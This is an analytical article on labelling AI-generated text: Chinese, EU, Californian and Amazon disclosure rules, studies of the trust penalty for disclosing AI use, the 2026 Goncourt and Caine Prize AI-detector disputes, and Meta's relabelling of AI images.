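China's rules are broader and have no exemption for text that an editor has reviewed. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label and hidden information in the file's metadata. For text, the visible label can be a note or symbol at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between. Services must add this label if they imitate a person in generating or editing text and the result could confuse the public.

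In China, users who publish AI-generated content online must also declare it themselves. They can ask a provider for text without the visible label, but only under a user agreement that makes them responsible for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. In the EU, by contrast, a newspaper that accepts responsibility for AI-generated text can be exempt from labelling it.

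The measures also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. The AI Act has no matching rule for ordinary users. Edwards concludes that Guillaume Meyer's tool for stripping Claude's watermark did not breach the Act, whose marking duties apply only to providers, though the tool might violate Anthropic's terms of service.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect the same week as the EU rules, requires disclosures only in AI-generated images, video and audio, as Barnes & Thornburg notes. It therefore didn't require Claude's text watermark, although Edwards suggests it may have. The Act's disclosure duties apply to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and each violation can cost a provider $5,000 a day. The Act can require a hidden disclosure in a report's AI-generated picture, but not in its text. Barnes & Thornburg adds that the United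 States has no general federal duty to disclose AI text, although consumer law still bans deceptive uses such as fake reviews.

Amazon's rule most directly addresses the argument between Claude's users and their critics. Since September 2023, authors who sell books through its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, have had to tell the company about AI-generated text but not about AI-assisted text. Text counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created the wording, even if the author edited it substantially. It is AI-assisted if the author wrote it and used AI to come up with ideas or to correct or improve the text.

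Amazon's test therefore depends on who wrote the first version. The Rands in Repose author, who wrote every page and used Claude for editing, would have nothing to declare. Feld would have to declare a novel whose chapters Phin drafts, even if he rewrites them thoroughly. Copyright law would still protect his creative changes. If someone took an entire plot from Claude but wrote the novel alone, Amazon would call the book AI-assisted. The declaration goes to Amazon, which did not show it to shoppers when the rule began.

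Amazon's and the EU's rules differ most on translation. A novelist who writes a book in Polish and has Claude translate it into English must tell Amazon that the English edition is AI-generated. Under the EU's guidelines, Anthropic does not have to mark the translation, and the novelist does not have to label it, since the book is fiction.

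## What marks cost writers, and whether people accept them

Under the EU's rules, a text can carry a watermark without needing a visible label, so most readers may never learn that an AI helped. The customers who cancelled in August worried about the clients and teachers who might find out, and expected them to decide that the AI had done the work and think less of whoever signed it.

Studies using visible labels and written disclosures suggest this fear is partly justified. People often judge writers more harshly for using AI, but the penalty varies considerably, and explaining that the AI only helped doesn't always reduce it.

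### Trust in people who admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment when someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it frequently.

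Some of this doesn't apply to writing. A professor who grades with AI has handed over a judgment that students expected the professor to make, which is more serious than having Claude word a memo. But in the experiments, job applicants who admitted using AI for a cover letter were also trusted less.

Schilke and Reimann also tested milder disclosures, that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output, and trust still fell. So someone like the radio host Erick Erickson might lose some trust just by mentioning that Claude had proofread a column.

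According to Ober, trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. Schilke called being exposed "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". In their own article, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), the two researchers conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

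Whether a writer does better by disclosing AI use depends on the risk of exposure. If disclosure lowers a client's trust in a consultant by 20% and exposure lowers it by 30% (the second figure is invented for this example), staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. A watermark raises that chance, so it gives a consultant who cares only about trust a reason to disclose first. Disclosure can't help a consultant whose work is falsely flagged, because they used no AI and have nothing to disclose.

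In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why trust falls. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. The ChatGPT group also found the director's way of working less typical and saw the director as less committed to the job and less authentic.

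A dismissal letter is a harsh test, since most people would want a boss to write one personally. The result is weaker evidence about how people would react to a routine memo about shifts. Schilke and Reimann also expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine, because people rarely question what seems normal.

### "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

More specifically, users feared that people would read a mark as "the AI did it". Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers tend to assume this. Their two experiments covered 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy ratings and people's willingness to share it by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for labelling it as false. The AI label had a similar effect whether the headline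 was true or false, and whether ChatGPT or a person had written it.

In the second experiment, some participants also got an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. The table shows the effect of the label compared with no label, on a six-point scale.

| What participants were told "AI-generated" meant | Effect of the label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
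| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who got no explanation reacted much like those who believed that AI had done everything, so the users were right about how readers interpret a label with no explanation. But the penalty was small, and an explanation made it statistically undetectable, even when AI had written the first draft. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on an article with a more representative sample of British adults, and likewise found that the label lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

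Explanations help much less with creative writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried many approaches, including presenting the work as a collaboration, but Berg said that "nothing reliably reduced the bias".

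One of the experiments used prize-winning short stories that people had presumably written without AI. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the story and others that a person had written it with an AI's help. Both groups liked it less than readers who thought a person had written it alone, and by almost exactly the same amount. If readers of novels react the same way, Brad Feld can expect saying that he writes "with" Phin to put them off nearly as much as saying that Phin wrote the whole book, even if he rewrites many of the chapters.

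In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, published in April 2026, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, sent by someone called JT. They then told participants that JT had written it alone, that an AI had written it without any help or oversight from JT, or that JT had used an AI "to assist them to refine and present their thoughts". The last description is close to how many of the August users saw their own work. Messages involving AI seemed less trustworthy and less authentic, and people were less willing to rely on them, yet participants also thought it important to disclose AI use.

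These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because the readers were judging different things. People reading a headline mainly want to know whether it is true, and a journalist's involvement reassures them. People reading a story or a colleague's email are also forming an opinion of the person it came from, and AI help leaves them less of that person's own work to judge. This explanation is likely but not certain, since the experiments also differed in their labels, questions and participants. If it is right, a line saying what Claude did would do Richard Echols little harm on a business document but would protect a novelist less.

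### The label and the text behind it

Readers might also penalize AI writing because they find the writing itself bland. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested this with unlabeled AI-altered posts and found no significant effect on readers' ratings. Readers couldn't detect the AI's involvement, so the penalty in other studies probably comes from being told about it. A letter that Claude worded may therefore serve its purpose until a test reveals that AI was used.

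The same study gives a good reason to tell readers anyway. When a writer asks an AI to add new material, the post can seem more credible even though nobody has checked the additions, and readers can't tell where they came from. The firm date that Claude added to the footbridge letter is a harmless example.

Some labels barely change what readers think of a text. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The differences were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty. Nearly one in seven of the people originally recruited couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author.

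People guessed that the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when the label named a human author, and about six when it named Claude. This is a serious problem for the neighbour who spent an afternoon on the footbridge letter, because a councillor who learned only that Claude had worded it might well assume it took six minutes, which would be about right for the other neighbour.

Participants who liked AI were about as willing to recommend the story under either name, while those who disliked AI preferred the human name. An average penalty can therefore be a poor guide to how a particular client will react.

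Even a small penalty can matter when judges rank texts against each other, because a slightly lower score can keep a writer from winning. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, found that disclosure may significantly reduce the share of top-ranked texts that contain AI-generated content.

### The Goncourt longlist

Two literary disputes in the autumn of 2026 showed how much an accusation of AI use can harm a writer. Both accusations relied on style detectors, and the reports mention no watermark test in either case.

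On 2 September the Académie Goncourt named 16 books to the longlist for France's best-known literary prize, including *C'était ça ou mourir*, the first novel by the Canadian-Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien. It removed the novel on 25 September. The prize is worth only about €10 but can add hundreds of thousands of sales, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026).

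An anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude", roughly "Expose your Claude", first said that an AI had written almost the whole novel, and an analysis by Pangram then supported the claim. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), a French news digest, Pangram's creator had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and carried some uncertainty. The Academy concluded that the book was, in all likelihood, very largely the product of an AI. Orélien denied the accusations, which also included plagiarism. His Canadian publisher suspended promotion of the book.

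Philippe Claudel, the Academy's president, defended the decision on French radio a month later. He said that everything pointed the same way whichever detector they used, and also cited the plagiarism allegations, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). Detectors may rely on similar features of prose and so make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it sounds. The plagiarism allegations also make it hard to know what Orélien would have lost through suspicion of AI alone.

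The suspicion soon spread to other writers. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reported that all eight novels on the next list, announced on 6 October, were run through the latest version of Pangram.

### The Caine Prize story

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a boy whose family falls on hard times. Soon afterwards, on Sunday 11 October, the American magazine The Atlantic published an article by Vauhini Vara saying that Pangram had classified the story as entirely AI-generated. Vara also criticised the story as "maudlin and full of tired tropes", in a passage quoted by allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026).

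*Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), a BBC report republished by The Zimbabwean, quotes Kundizeza's reply on X, "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter." Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, complained that she had heard about the allegation only on the Friday before The Atlantic's article came out. She wished the magazine had found "evidence of real human investigation" to set beside Pangram's result. Vara said Pangram's internal research showed that its assessments were rarely wrong. Several African writers thought such accusations were mainly being made against writers who were not white.

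In November the prize's organisers confirmed Kundizeza as the winner after a forensic review, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review*. The review found "no evidence" that he had used generative AI, as quoted in Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026), though no review can prove that a writer never used a chatbot. By then Kundizeza had spent about a month defending a story that should have been building his reputation.

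The Goncourt Academy and the Caine Prize reached opposite decisions after similar results from a style detector. The Academy was choosing whom to keep on a longlist, also had a plagiarism allegation to consider, and acted on what it thought likely. The Caine Prize would have had to take back an award, and it waited for a review.

A watermark test could hardly have settled either case. Orélien's novel was already on the longlist a month after the EU's marking rules took effect, so any text from Claude in it would almost certainly have been unmarked, and a negative result would not have cleared anyone.

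Both writers denied using AI. If they had instead argued, like the Reddit user, that they supplied the instructions, context and decisions, they would probably still have failed in a literary competition. The Academy said it wanted to promote literature written by women and men, and a novelist who had only directed an AI would be unlikely to meet that description.

### Four to one in favour

Although marks can harm writers, most people seem to want them. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, according to Willison's account of a 2024 Wall Street Journal report. In the same survey of users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it alone had watermarks.

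One survey asked the public about a tool that would mostly be used on other people's writing, while the other asked ChatGPT users about a mark on their own. One person can easily hold both views, just as a shopkeeper may support a law that closes every shop on Sundays but refuse to be the only one in the street to close. If both surveys had covered the same people, and all of them had taken a side, at least one in ten would have both favoured detection and planned to use ChatGPT less.

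An OpenAI spokesperson also raised the concern that the detector could particularly affect non-native English speakers, according to The Decoder (2024). Many of them use a chatbot to put their own thoughts into good English, so their text could be marked more often than text by people who find English easy.

People in more recent studies also supported disclosure, though they weren't asked about invisible watermarks. In 2024, Altay and Gilardi asked participants which uses of AI deserved a label on a headline. Support averaged 5.8 out of 7 when AI had written the whole article and about 5.1 for other uses. The people who gave JT lower ratings in 2026 also thought disclosure was important.

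Since 2023, a growing share of the public has started using AI. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who had ever used an AI system rose from 40% to 61% in a year, and weekly use nearly doubled to 34%. More of the people who would like to check others' writing now also have to worry about their own being checked.

The condition about a rival still matters outside the EU, where people who dislike Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT. Inside the EU, switching to another large company's model should make no difference.

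### "Made with AI" becomes "AI info"

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced a similar complaint after it began labeling images "Made with AI" in spring 2024. It decided which images to label partly by reading the metadata that editing programs leave in a file. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs that they had only retouched. Removing a speck of dust with an editing tool could leave the same kind of signal as generating the whole picture.

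In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could click to learn more. Meta acknowledged that the old wording had not always matched what people expected. In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it in view for content that AI had generated.

The photographers' complaint was much like the one Echols and Erickson made about text, and Meta's response suggests that companies can take it seriously without abandoning marks. The new wording no longer told people that AI had made the photograph, but it was vaguer, and Altay and Gilardi found that people who get no explanation of an AI label tend to assume the most AI involvement. Someone who sees "AI info" and doesn't click may still think the picture is fake. An explanation on the label itself, such as "retouched with AI", would probably help the photographer more.

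### When the mark is invisible and required by law

Anthropic can't reword its mark as Meta did, because a watermark has no wording. People learn about the watermark only through a detector's report, and whoever receives the report can describe it in their own words. Even if the report from Anthropic's detector read "Claude worded or edited parts of this text", a university could still write "AI-generated" in a letter to a student. To avoid repeating Meta's mistake, Anthropic would have to persuade the people who use its detector to pass on the explanation with the result.

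Anthropic also has less freedom than Meta had to scale back its marking if people complain. Meta had chosen its own label and could move it out of sight. In the EU, Anthropic could at most stop marking exempt text such as translations.

Writers whose text carries an invisible mark avoid the small penalty that a visible label would bring each time someone read their work. They face a penalty only if someone tests the text, but Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed is worse than disclosing AI use. Writers who have already told the client they used Claude have much less to fear from a detector.

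A compulsory mark has one advantage for the writer, in that it doesn't look like a confession. If every large provider marks its text, a watermark shows only that the writer used one of their models, as many people now do. That might eventually make AI use seem ordinary, which Schilke and Reimann expect to reduce the penalty. But an invisible mark will do little to speed this up, because people won't notice how many of the letters, reports and emails they already trust contain one.
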